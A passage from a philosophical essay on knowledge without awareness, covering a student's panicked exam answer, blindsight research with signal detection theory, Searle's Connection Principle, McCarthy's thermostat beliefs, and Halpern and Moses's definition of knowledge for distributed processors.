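The two sides agree on nearly everything about Kate. They think that she had the date in memory, that it guided her answer and that she had no feeling of knowing it. Rose and Schaffer call the stored information a belief, while Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel want more consistency before they use that word. Neither side thinks knowledge requires feeling sure. Someone who thinks it does can still say that Kate didn't know the date, but then has to explain what her studying gave her that Sloan lacked.

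### What people mean when they say that a machine knows

Murray and colleagues also used a story about a cash register, the closest any of these surveys came to a computer. Buckwalter and colleagues left it out when they chose Karen, Cassie and God as the three cases they thought most promising for challenging the belief requirement. People say in conversation that a cash register knows the price of milk, and they now say similar things about language models. Researchers could survey how many people would stand by such remarks, and whether they would also say that the model believes what it knows.

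If most people in such a survey said that a language model knows the capital of France but feels nothing and agrees to nothing, then "know" as they use it would not require feeling or assent. This result would count against the claim that knowledge without awareness is a contradiction in terms, and it would fit Craig's proposal that people use the word to pick out good informants.

But the answers could not show whether the model has knowledge. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel told people that Kate had studied the date and recited it a few hours before the question came up, so readers knew where her answer came from and only had to decide whether to call it knowledge. With a language model, the source of the answer is in doubt, and surveying people who have never examined one can't settle it. Their answers would mostly reflect what they suppose such a program is.

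The study about God shows how large this effect can be. Buckwalter and colleagues asked 102 people whether God knows that 2 + 2 = 4, and then whether they believed in God. Of the believers, 94 per cent said that God knows it, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The two groups could have meant the same thing by "know" and disagreed only about whether God exists. Researchers surveying people about language models would therefore have to ask how they think the models work, to separate their views about the models from their views about what "know" means.

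The wording would need as much care. The share of people who say that Kate believes the date depends on whether a sleeping friend appears in the story. If disapproval makes people more willing to say that a professor knows something, it might have the same effect when a chatbot has just given someone dangerous advice. In earlier studies, about 10 to 20 per cent of people were willing to say that a person knows something false, so it would mean very little if a small minority said that a till knows things.

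### Telling a hidden ability from a lucky guess

Kate and Sloan each gave a right answer that felt like a guess. An examiner who sees only their papers cannot tell which of them knew. If she asks them whether they knew (a report test), both will say no. She needs another way to find out whether each answer came from memory.

The simplest test is to remove the mask. With a packed glass, that means taking off the packing and striking the glass again. The examiner can let Kate calm down, keep her away from her books, and ask for the date again without first telling her whether she was right. If Kate now says "1603" at once and explains that she learned it last week, it becomes much more likely that she answered from memory during the exam. If she only repeats "1603", that proves little, because a person who guessed may remember her guess.

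The examiner should also vary the wording. She might ask in what year James VI of Scotland became king of England on Elizabeth's death, or how long after the defeat of the Spanish Armada in 1588 Elizabeth died. A student who knows the date can use it to answer both, but one who has only learned to complete a particular sentence with a number will do no better than E.P., the amnesic patient who could supply a missing word until the researchers replaced another word in the sentence with a synonym. The examiner shouldn't rely on a single variation, because a student might know when Elizabeth died and be bad at subtraction.

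A longer test under pressure would show whether Kate's memory still guides her answers when she feels she is guessing. If the test were forced-choice, she would have to pick one of the given answers even when her mind went blank. Suppose it has ten questions with five options each, and she calls every answer a guess. Pure guessing would give her two right on average, and six or more only about once in 160 attempts, so a score of six would be good evidence that she was drawing on something she had learned.

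One in five is the right chance rate only for someone who knows as little as Sloan. A student who has seen a few plays by Shakespeare might rule out three of the options without having learned the date, and would then guess right half the time. The examiner can find the proper rate by giving the same test to people with a similar general education who haven't taken the course. She could also include questions about dates from a part of the course that Kate missed. If Kate did equally well on those, what she had studied would not explain her score.

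Kate might score no better than these people under pressure and get everything right an hour later. Then the panic would have kept her from using her knowledge at all, and her "1603" would have been luck. That would be an odd result for a reliabilist, who would have to count the belief in her memory as knowledge and the answer on her paper as a fluke.

Any student who fails can claim that panic masked what she knew, so the examiner needs evidence of the panic as well as of the knowledge. It would help to find that Kate regularly loses marks under time pressure on questions she answered easily the day before. Kasirzadeh and McGeer would say that her disposition to give the right date is strong but not robust, because she gives it reliably in calm conditions but not in others. If Kate never gave the date under any conditions, the examiner would have no reason to think she knew it. Researchers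 who suspect that a language model encodes an answer it does not give can look for it in the model's internal activity, but an examiner has to rely on what Kate does.

Even a good total leaves some doubt about any one answer. If Kate knew five of the ten answers and guessed the rest, she would on average guess one correctly and score six. The total doesn't show which answer was the lucky one. To find out, the examiner has to reword the questions Kate got right and ask them again.

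## Blindsight: correct answers about things a person reports not seeing

Kate felt that she was guessing a date she had learned, and some people with damage at the back of the brain feel that they are guessing about things in front of their eyes. They report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but when an experimenter makes them choose between two answers about what is there, they are right much more often than chance would explain. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues called this blindsight. Dr Z and H.M. may have been fully aware of what they were doing and forgotten it later, but a blindsight patient denies being aware of a light even while pointing to it.

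The main route from the eye leads to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. The V1 on each side serves the opposite half of the visual field, so a person who loses the left one reports being blind to everything to the right of where she is looking. Other routes bypass V1 and contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve (Weiskrantz, 1996, *Blindsight revisited*). Monkeys without V1 can still learn to respond to lights and patterns. Researchers discovered blindsight when they tested human patients much as they had tested animals, without relying on the patients to say what they saw. Only a minority of people with damage to V1 have shown blindsight.

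### D.B. and G.Y.

When D.B. was 26, doctors found a malformation of the blood vessels at the back of his right hemisphere. A surgeon removed it in 1973, along with tissue extending about six centimetres forward from the rear tip of the brain. According to a description of the operation quoted by Trevethan and colleagues, the removed tissue probably included most of the area that contains V1. Afterwards D.B. said he saw nothing in the left half of his visual field.

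Weiskrantz and his colleagues published their experiments with him in 1974. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes how they flashed a light in his blind half-field and asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched its position only weakly. He was much more accurate when he reached for the light with a finger, especially if it was large. He also distinguished an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, at rates well above chance.

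D.B. probably told X from O by the slant of the lines, not by recognising the letters, and he described a "feeling" that the figure was jagged or smooth. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips recalls that when Weiskrantz later used figures whose lines had matching slants, D.B. did no better than chance. He could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides.

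G.Y., the most studied blindsight patient, lost nearly all of his left V1 after a traffic accident at the age of eight. He says he can't see anything to his right and used to walk into lamp-posts as a boy. In a 1997 experiment, a black disc flashed during one of two short intervals, and he had to say which. When he knew where to expect the disc, he was right on 98 and 97 per cent of trials at two places in his blind half-field, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. He reported being aware of the disc on only 65 and 62 per cent of the trials. At the first place, he therefore reported no awareness on 35 of every hundred trials but made only two mistakes, so he was right on at least 33 of those 35.

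Weiskrantz describes another experiment, in which G.Y. used one pair of keys to say which way a spot had moved and a second pair to say whether he had experienced it at all. As the experimenters lowered the contrast, he reported awareness much less often but kept choosing the right direction. He could also judge the direction of slow movements that he reported no awareness of.

Some early critics suspected that light was straying into the healthy half of the visual field. Researchers tested this with the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Patients could not detect a light that fell entirely on the blind spot, but they detected the same light in the blind field around it, so they were not relying on scattered light. Other critics suggested that small islands of V1 had survived. G.Y. does have a remnant that serves the centre of his vision, but researchers who mapped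 the rest with an eye tracker found no others.

### Sensitivity and caution

The lasting objection is that the patients see faintly and are cautious about saying so. Someone who catches a dim flicker but isn't sure of it may say "no" when asked whether there was a light, and still do well when she has to say where it was. Phillips and Block discuss this as the "problem of the criterion" in a debate about unconscious perception.

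Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such decisions, separates the two things that affect a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a light appears on some trials and not on others. The hit rate, H, is the proportion of lights to which the subject says yes. The false-alarm rate, F, is the proportion of blank trials on which she says yes. The theory assumes that every trial produces some activity in her visual system, which varies at random but tends to be greater when there is a light. She says yes when the activity exceeds a level called her criterion. If the activity follows a bell curve for lights and another of the same width for blanks, her sensitivity is

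d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and her caution is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. The measure d′ is the distance between the two curves. The measure c is 0 for someone with no bias and rises as a person becomes more reluctant to say yes.

A subject who says yes to 16 per cent of the lights and 2 per cent of the blanks would have a d′ of about 1.06 and a c of about 1.52, since z(0.16) is about −0.99 and z(0.02) about −2.05. Because she denies 84 per cent of the lights, an examiner might well call her blind. Suppose the experimenter then shows a light in one of two intervals and requires her to say which. She needs no criterion for this, because she can pick the interval that produced more activity. The difference in activity between the interval with the light and the one without it averages d′, with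 a standard deviation of √2. She therefore chooses correctly when a standard normal variable falls below 1.06/√2, or 0.75, which happens about 77 per cent of the time. The same sensitivity can thus lead her to deny most of the lights and still choose well between intervals.

G.Y. was even more cautious than this subject. Phillips reports that G.Y.'s c was about 2 when he answered yes or no, and about 0 in forced choice. With a d′ of 1.06, a c of 2 would mean saying yes to only about 7 per cent of lights. Weiskrantz thought researchers had answered the objection by showing that a patient's criterion can change without changing his sensitivity. But a critic who thinks the patient sees faintly would also expect this, because a change in caution should not affect d′.

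Azzopardi and Cowey (1997), in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, tested the objection better by measuring the sensitivity of a patient, G.Y., separately from his caution. For stationary patterns, he was more sensitive in forced choice than in yes-or-no answers, even after the correction by √2. Healthy people viewing barely visible patterns showed no such gap. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found the same gap in two monkeys that had lost V1 on one side. For moving targets, however, G.Y.'s sensitivity was the same in both tasks, so a difference in caution could explain that part of his blindsight.

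### Phillips's case for faint conscious vision

Phillips thinks caution can explain the stationary patterns too. If G.Y.'s criterion for saying yes varied between trials, his yes-or-no answers would make his vision seem less sensitive than it was. His forced choices would be affected much less, because he only had to compare two intervals. Azzopardi and Cowey themselves proposed this explanation in 2001 and found signs of such variation in how his answers depended on earlier trials.

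His positive evidence comes mostly from experiments that changed how patients were asked about awareness. In one study, G.Y. pressed a key whenever he "saw" a bright spot, and he hardly ever pressed it for spots in the blind half-field. When told to press if he was "aware" of something, he responded to spots across large parts of it. Another patient, S.L., at first had to call each answer "seen" or "guessed". A second experiment gave her four options, including "weak experience", and showed that her earlier "guessed" answers had covered both weak experience and none. When she reported no experience, she did no better than chance.

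The patients' descriptions also suggest that they experience something, though not ordinary sight. G.Y. compared a moving target to a black shadow on a black background, and to a mouse under a blanket. He said that when conditions were right, he felt "absolutely sure" that something had happened. Another patient, E.Y., could reach for a light but said it looked like nothing at all. Phillips thinks such people are reluctant to say "I see it" because what they experience has little in common with what they used to call seeing. He finds this simpler than supposing that an unconscious signal guides some of their choices and a conscious one guides others.

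Alexander and Cowey's experiments on colour in 2010 support his view that very little of normal vision survives. G.Y. scored 92 per cent when he had to say whether a patch was red or blue, but only 48 per cent, no better than chance, when he kept his eyes shut until the patch had appeared. He may have been responding to how strongly a change stood out rather than to colour.

### Michel and Lau's reply

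The strongest evidence against Phillips comes from comparing G.Y.'s two half-fields. Michel and Lau's *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* cites a 2011 experiment in which researchers showed weaker patterns on his good side so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers about the blind side, which makes general timidity an unlikely explanation. But his high bets matched his correct answers less closely on that side. He seems to have known that he was good at the task but to have been less able to tell which trials he had got right.

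Phillips had already replied that equal scores do not mean equal experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell from the position of the lit lamp that a traffic light is red, and do as well as someone who sees the colour. If the blind side gave G.Y. a stranger experience, he might have been more cautious about calling it awareness. Michel and Lau answer that this explanation is ad hoc unless Phillips can say what else the supposed experience does. They also point out that S.L. was at chance in four of her five tasks and still reported awareness more than half the time. Her reports can't have been a good guide to whether she had the information she needed.

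They also argue that a vague impression that something is there cannot explain how a patient tells one feature from another. This argument is stronger for direction of motion than for colour. G.Y. said that a red patch gave him a stronger feeling than a green one, so he could have told them apart by the strength of the impression. He could not have judged in this way whether a spot had moved up or down. To explain his judgements of direction, Phillips has to suppose that G.Y. faintly experienced the direction even when he pressed the key for no experience at all.

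These disagreements stem from different views of what c measures. Phillips treats the criterion as the point at which a person is willing to say yes. Michel and Lau think there may also be a perceptual criterion, a level that brain activity must reach before the person experiences anything. For example, brain cells that respond to elephants occasionally fire when no elephant is present, but people don't see one. If damage to V1 has left the signal below the perceptual criterion, a patient who says "nothing there" is describing his experience correctly. The formula gives the same c whether he experiences nothing or experiences something but is unwilling to say yes. Michel and Lau cite experiments on mice as evidence that c can change with perception. Researchers altered activity in V1 and shifted the animals' criterion with little effect on their sensitivity.

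The case for some conscious experience is good when the target moves fast or has high contrast, and Michel and Lau accept it for those targets. For slow, faint or stationary targets, the evidence is mixed, and G.Y.'s reports cannot settle the question because their accuracy is disputed. *The nature of blindsight* (2022) still treats unconscious vision as one of the rival models because of the matched scores and the advantage in forced choice.

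### Whether the patient knows where the light is

If Phillips is right, blindsight is not an example of knowledge without awareness, because the patient was aware of the light. If Michel and Lau are right that G.Y. experienced nothing on some trials, a reliabilist can say that he knew where the light was, because a reliable process gave him the right answer. How reliable the process was depends on the task. A score of 98 per cent is a good basis for a claim to knowledge. In a different experiment, G.Y. had to say whether a striped pattern was in the upper or lower part of his blind half-field, and at high contrast he was right 64 per cent of the time. That was better than chance, but a process that is wrong on more than a third of trials doesn't give anyone knowledge.

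Reliabilism also requires a belief for knowledge, and G.Y. may not have had one. Kate could have recalled the date once she calmed down, but calming down would not make a blindsight patient recognise that he saw the light. G.Y. may still have had what Buckwalter and colleagues call a thin belief, which requires only that he represent and store the information as true.

The experiment with the striped pattern gives another reason for doubt. In one version, the experimenters asked G.Y. to name the part where the pattern was not. On his good side he did this better as the contrast rose, but on his blind side he named the part where the pattern was on 62 per cent of high-contrast trials, almost as often as under the ordinary instructions. A person who knows where something is can normally say where it isn't. G.Y. could have given the opposite of his usual guess, but he evidently didn't. Phillips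 suggests that he planned to switch his answer only when he "saw" the pattern, which he almost never thought he did. In that case his strategy was bad and the result is weak evidence about what he knew. If he could not have switched even with a better strategy, his ability was too inflexible to count as much more than a habit of response.

The philosopher Declan Smithies denies that the patient's visual information could give him knowledge, because he thinks justification requires consciousness. On his view, someone who sees a light has a reason to believe it is there because of how things look to her. The patient has no such visual experience, so the signal in his brain gives him no reason to believe anything, however reliable it is. Smithies can still accept that people have justified beliefs while they sleep, since he thinks a standing belief is partly a disposition to make a conscious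 judgement.

An internalist can also explain what G.Y. gained from years of experiments. If researchers have told a patient that his guesses are nearly always right, he can infer from his inclination to say "left" that the light is probably on the left. An internalist could accept this as knowledge too, because the patient can bring both his inclination and his record to mind. But a new patient who does just as well on his first day has no such record.

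Jacob Berger, Bence Nanay and Jake Quilty-Dunn defend unconscious perceptual justification with a dilemma. The leading theories that explain consciousness by what it does in the mind do not give it any special power to justify beliefs. If consciousness is instead something more than its effects, it is mysterious why only conscious states should justify beliefs. Smithies could point to Norman, the clairvoyant whose belief about the President seems unreasonable although it is reliable. But Norman's belief would seem no more reasonable if it came with a vivid picture of the President in New York. He has no grounds for trusting his clairvoyance, and an experience alone would not supply them.

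### A patient who prompts himself

On the usual account, a blindsight patient differs from a sighted person in two ways. He has no experience of what is in the blind field, and he doesn't use the information until someone tells him to guess. In a common example, a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water on his blind side. People who deny that he knows the glass is there may be influenced more by his failure to reach than by his lack of experience.

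Block separated the two differences with an imaginary "superblindsighter" who has taught himself to guess without an experimenter's prompting. Facts about his blind field come to him, as the solution to a problem sometimes does. He says there is an X on his left, believes it and acts on it, but insists that he doesn't see it the way he sees things on his right. In Block's terms, he has access consciousness of the X but no phenomenal consciousness of it.

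It is hard to deny that the superblindsighter knows about the X if he is nearly always right. He can volunteer the information and combine it with other things he knows, so he would make a good informant in Craig's sense. If he does know, lack of experience cannot be what stops the ordinary patient from knowing. Smithies has to say that even the superblindsighter must rely on his track record, and that when facts first came to him he was in no better position than Norman.

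No one has found a patient who clearly fits Block's description, though some subjects come close. T.N., who had damage on both sides, walked down a corridor and around the obstacles in it without help. A monkey called Helen seemed completely blind after Weiskrantz removed her V1. Weiskrantz's student Nicholas Humphrey recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* (2025) that he played with her and rewarded her for responding to things by sight. Within hours, he writes, she was taking pieces of apple from his hand. Seven years later she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick peanuts off the floor. But nobody could ask Helen what she experienced, so she may have regained conscious sight. Phillips thinks the thirsty patient is a poor example, because people with blindsight can't recognise the shape of a glass, and someone who doubts there is a glass won't reach for it.

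Even the superblindsighter is conscious of his thought that there is an X. His case is evidence that a person can know about something he does not experience. A machine that is never conscious would have neither the experience nor the conscious thought.

### States that could become conscious

In 1990 Searle argued that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious. This principle, which he called the Connection Principle, would rule out such a machine but not the sleeping mathematician, or Kate during her panic. His reason was that mental states represent things in a particular way. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff. Searle thought that neither the man's behaviour nor a description of his brain cells could establish which he wanted, and that only the way the desire is, or would be, present to consciousness could. On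 this view, a state that could never become conscious would not represent anything in a particular way, so it would not be mental.

If believing and knowing are mental states, then something that could never be conscious knows nothing. This is the strongest argument for denying that such a machine knows anything while still accepting the human cases. Dr Z, K.C. and Kate could all bring what they knew to mind at some point.

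Blindsight is harder to fit into Searle's account, because a patient's information about the light may never become conscious. Searle allowed for such cases by imagining people who want water but have a "blockage" that permanently keeps the desire out of consciousness. He still counted them as wanting water because their brains are in the state that makes other people aware of wanting it. He noted that the same reasoning would let us ascribe visual knowledge to blindsight patients. This is uncertain, because their signals bypass V1 and may not produce the brain state that a sighted person has when seeing the light.

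Block objected that this reasoning would count far too many things as mental. Many English speakers pronounce a hard g in "finger" but not in "singer", and they may be following an unconscious rule that depends on whether the word comes from a verb ending in "-ng". If they learn that "to bling" means to look under tables, they will call someone who does it a "blinger", without the hard g. They can't become aware of applying such a rule, so Searle would deny that it is a mental state. But we can imagine people in the same brain state who are conscious of applying it. By Searle's reasoning, something is then blocking the speakers' awareness of the rule, and it is mental after all. Block conceded that there is no strong evidence that such a rule governs pronunciation, but argued that Searle could not exclude it on principle.

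Block also asked what Searle meant by "conscious". If Searle meant that a state is available for reasoning and report, then two states could differ only in what they are connected to, and it is unclear why that difference should make only one of them mental. If he meant experience, he had to show that the states he excluded involve no experience. A part of the brain could have experiences that the parts responsible for speech have no access to.

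The principle works against machines only if "in principle" is read in a way that includes the people with the blockage and excludes the machine. Otherwise a critic can extend Block's argument by imagining a conscious robot whose computer is in the same state as an unconscious machine's, and say that the machine merely has a blockage. Searle would reply that two things running the same program are not thereby in the same state, because consciousness depends on what their material can cause. He would then have to explain which physical similarities matter and why a blindsight patient has enough of them.

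The principle also depends on Searle's argument about water. Block thought defenders of unconscious mental states should challenge that argument with the theory that the brain represents things in an inner code. If the code has different symbols for water and H₂O, the man's desire involves one symbol rather than the other, whether or not he could ever become conscious of the desire. A follower of Searle has to explain why such a difference would not be enough. The Chinese Room, if it works, provides a reason, because the man inside the room handles distinct symbols that mean nothing to him.

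Finally, the principle can't be used to determine which machines could never be conscious. After decades of experiments, researchers still disagree about whether G.Y. was aware of a faint patch of light, even though he could answer their questions and compare the patch with what he saw in the healthy half of his visual field.

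## Defining knowledge for thermostats and processors

Under Searle's Connection Principle, a machine that could never be conscious would have no beliefs, and therefore no knowledge. Computer scientists have usually started from a practical need. To design or repair a machine, they have to describe what information its parts have about each other and the world, and "know" and "believe" are convenient words for this. Some have tried to define these words precisely enough to apply them to a machine without first deciding whether it is conscious.

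### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, who gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to say a machine has a belief if the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Saying so is useful if it helps someone understand how the machine works, predict what it will do, or repair it.

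McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature and off when it is a degree above. He credited it with three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and the goal that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also doesn't have to understand the concept "too cold". McCarthy explained that the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the thermostat's.

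He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, but said that doing so becomes more useful when a system has several parts. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Each hypothesis pointed to a different part to check. Both were wrong. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck.

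McCarthy also wanted to say that a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut still knows whether the room is too cold, since saying so might help someone fix it. The cut wires hide its capacity, much as panic hid Kate's knowledge of a date.

He thought people should credit a machine only with beliefs that are fairly consistent, change with what the machine detects, and explain its behaviour as a way of reaching its goals. They should also credit it with no more beliefs than its behaviour requires, so a stone has none.

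Searle thought the thermostat example alone refuted McCarthy's approach. In the 1980 article that introduced the Chinese Room, he wrote that the study of the mind starts from certain facts, including that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He asked readers to consider what it would take for a piece of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, which could be strong or weak, nervous or secure. He argued that if thermostats had beliefs, minds would be everywhere.

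McCarthy's rule against unnecessary beliefs partly answers this last point. He also found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats. His condition for legitimacy is easier to attack. We can expect a person who believes that the room is too cold to put on a jumper, complain or shut a window, and to change her mind if someone shows her that the thermometer is broken. We can expect a thermostat with the same "belief" only to send a signal to the furnace. The two ascriptions overlap, but they don't give the same information.

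The philosopher Daniel Dennett considers this a difference of degree. To take the "intentional stance" towards something is to predict its behaviour by assuming that it will do what is rational given its beliefs and goals. Dennett thinks that anything whose behaviour can be predicted this way, reliably enough and over a wide enough range, has beliefs. McCarthy considered this view very similar to his own, but he was more interested in which particular beliefs a machine has. He thought Dennett credited chess programs with too many, because the programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. He also distinguished between using a law of logic, which many programs did, and believing it, which would require a program to represent sentences about sentences.

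### What a processor can rule out

Network engineers also say that machines know things. For example, they say that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows its message has arrived, so it can delete its copy and send the next message. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) made this usage precise enough for proofs.

They describe a system by the set R of all its possible runs, where a run is one complete course of events from the start. A point (r, t) is a moment t in a run r. At each point, a processor has a local state, which is all the information it holds at that moment. Writing Kᵢφ for "processor i knows that φ", the definition is:

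Kᵢφ is true at (r, t) if and only if φ is true at every point (r′, t′) in R where processor i has the same local state as it has at (r, t).

So a processor knows whatever is true in every possible situation that would leave it in its present state.

Suppose a processor stores the reading of a temperature sensor that is accurate to within one degree, and that all temperatures and readings are whole numbers. The sensor reads 20. The processor could be in this state at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, but at no other temperature. All three are above 18, so the processor knows that the temperature is above 18. But it doesn't know that the temperature is exactly 20, even if it is, because the processor could be in the same state at 19 or 21.

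Nothing false can count as known, because the definition always covers the actual situation. Lucky guesses don't count either, and the definition does not mention belief. But what the processor knows depends on which runs the engineer includes in R. If R includes runs in which the sensor jams at 20 whatever the temperature, the processor could be in the same state on a freezing day. It then doesn't know that the temperature is above 18, even while the sensor is working. Henry had a similar problem among the barn façades. An engineer choosing R has to decide which situations to consider, just as a reliabilist does.

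### Knowing that one knows, without reflection

On this definition, any processor that knows something also knows that it knows it. The processor has the same local state in all three cases compatible with a reading of 20, so in all three it knows that the temperature is above 18. "The processor knows that the temperature is above 18" is therefore true in every situation it cannot rule out, so it knows that too. By the same argument, it knows that it knows that it knows, and so on. Likewise, when it doesn't know something, such as whether the temperature is exactly 20, it knows that it doesn't.

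The processor doesn't reflect or compute anything to gain this second-order knowledge. Halpern and Moses point out that their definition ascribes knowledge to a processor that isn't necessarily "aware" of it. McCarthy's thermostat has no beliefs about its own beliefs, but the same device would have endless knowledge about its own knowledge if an engineer described it as a processor, only because the definitions differ.

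Williamson's argument that people can know things without knowing that they know them assumes that someone judging a tree's height by eye can never rule out a height one inch below the true one. The corresponding assumption is false for the processor. If the temperature is 19 and the sensor reads 20, the processor knows that the temperature isn't 18, one degree below the true value, because the engineer has stipulated that the sensor's error is never more than one degree. Human eyesight has no such exact limit, so this example doesn't show that Williamson is wrong about people.

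Knowledge about knowledge matters when several processors have to act together. In a well-known problem, two generals on separate hills will win if they attack at the same moment, and either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows it, so B sends an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows the plan, but B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived. Each message that gets through adds at most one more level of knowledge about what the other general knows.

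Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, which means both generals know of the attack, both know that both know, and so on at every level. They also prove that no number of messages can create common knowledge of the attack if any message might be lost. Generals who attack only when they are certain to attack together will therefore never attack, even if every message arrives.

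The definition's breadth is an advantage in proofs like this. Halpern and Moses often base a processor's knowledge on its complete history, including every message it has sent or received, whether or not it still stores them. If a processor cannot do a task even knowing everything that follows from its complete history, a better program or a larger memory won't help.

### A machine that wrote a sonnet

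Jefferson demanded that a machine know that it had written its sonnet. By this definition, it knows this if it could not be in its present local state without having written a sonnet. Suppose the machine adds an entry to a log whenever it finishes a poem, and nothing else can add entries. If the log has an entry for a sonnet, the machine knows that it wrote the sonnet. It also knows that it knows this, even if it never reads the log.

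Erasing a machine's log entry for a sonnet removes its knowledge that it wrote one if the erasure returns the machine to a state it could have reached without writing anything. Halpern and Moses describe such a machine as "forgetting", because two different pasts have led to the same state. If the erasure leaves an unexplained gap in the numbering, the machine may still know that it wrote something. The knowledge can also disappear while the entry remains. If an operator could have typed the same entry by hand, the machine could have reached its present state without writing a sonnet, so it doesn't know that it wrote one, even though the log is correct.

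If the engineer instead bases knowledge on the machine's complete history, the machine knows that it wrote the sonnet even if someone erases the entire log. Halpern and Moses leave this choice to whoever describes the system, and they also allow knowledge to depend on only part of a processor's memory.

Jefferson would hardly have accepted the local-state definition, and other people would doubt it too. H.M.'s practice at tracing a star in a mirror must have changed his brain, or he wouldn't have improved. If we treat his whole brain as the local state, and it could have reached its exact state on the third day only through that practice, then he "knew" that he had practised, although he had no memory of it. To avoid this result, we could count only information that he could report or reason with. But then knowledge depends on access to information, and the local-state definition doesn't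 explain what access is.

### Knowing every consequence

The main fault of the definition is that it makes a processor know everything that follows logically from what it knows. If a processor knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, both are true in every situation it can't rule out. Then ψ is true in all of those situations too, so the processor knows ψ. It also counts as knowing every truth of logic and mathematics, because these are true in every situation. The logician Jaakko Hintikka named this the problem of logical omniscience.

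A processor that stores the number 8,051, for example, knows that its number is 83 times 97, even if it has no program for factoring or multiplication. A component with only one possible state can't store anything, but it still knows that 8,051 is 83 times 97, along with every other fact that holds throughout the system. By McCarthy's distinction, such a component knows all the laws of logic without using or believing them.

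A person whose locker number is 8,051 usually doesn't know its factors. Rose and Schaffer held that adults know simple sums they have never considered, because they would answer them correctly at once. That explanation doesn't extend to sums they would get wrong or give up on.

The definition is unsuitable for studying codes because it implies that a processor knows every consequence of what it knows. The RSA cipher relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product, which is public. Under the definition, an eavesdropper who sees the product immediately "knows" the primes, and so has what she needs to read the messages. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, note that changing which situations a processor can tell apart doesn't solve this problem.

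### Adding an algorithm

As a remedy, Halpern, Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed in 1994 to give each processor an algorithm for working out what it knows. The algorithm takes a statement φ and the processor's local state, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The processor has algorithmic knowledge of φ, written Xᵢφ, if the algorithm returns "Yes" for φ. The algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only when the processor knows φ by the original local-state definition, and "No" only when it doesn't.

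Suppose the processor that stores 8,051 is asked whether its number has any factors besides 1 and itself. Its program tries dividing the number by every prime up to 50 and answers "?" if none of them works. None does, so the processor answers "?" and has no algorithmic knowledge that the number has other factors. If an engineer raises the limit to 90, the program will find that 83 divides the number and answer "Yes". Both versions store the same number, so by the original definition they know the same facts about it, but only the version with the higher limit has algorithmic knowledge of this one.

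The result also depends on the question. Checking whether 8,051 is 83 times 97 takes a single multiplication, so a processor that can't find the factors could still answer "Yes" when someone suggests them. A proper description of the eavesdropper therefore has to cover both what she can produce and what she can confirm. A student who can pick the right date from a list but can't recall it has a similar limitation. A definition of knowledge for language models has to specify which questions to allow and how much computation the model may use.

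Mathematicians make a distinction of this sort when they call a prime number "known". Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses the largest prime known at the time, 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. A program could find the next larger prime given enough time, but nobody would call that prime known. Aaronson suggests that the difference is speed. The digits of 2ᵏ − 1 can be written out in a number of steps proportional to how many digits there are, but nobody knows a similarly fast method that provably finds the next prime. If a definition of knowledge ignores speed, anyone with a program that tries every possible divisor knows the factors of every number, even if the program would run for longer than the age of the universe.

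Halpern and Pucella show in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that if an algorithm's answers define what a processor knows, and the algorithm can be anything, then knowledge obeys no special laws. A processor may know two statements without knowing what follows from them, and it may know something without knowing that it knows it. It can even "know" something false, since the algorithm may answer "Yes" at random. Requiring the algorithm to be sound rules out false answers, but soundness is defined using the original notion of knowledge, which the algorithmic definition was meant to replace.

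The engineer also has to explain where the algorithm comes from. That is easy when she wrote the program, but harder when the algorithm belongs to an eavesdropper whose methods she doesn't know. If she assumes a method that is too weak, she will call a code safe when it isn't.

Halpern and Pucella compare this remedy with others. One is to list the statements that a processor knows, but this doesn't explain why those statements are on the list. Another is to allow "impossible worlds", situations that break the laws of logic, so that a processor might fail to rule out a world where 8,051 is prime. A third is to require that a processor be "aware" of any statement it knows. Awareness here is only a set of statements that the engineer assigns to the processor, so a machine with no experiences could meet the requirement, even though the word sounds like what people find missing in machines.

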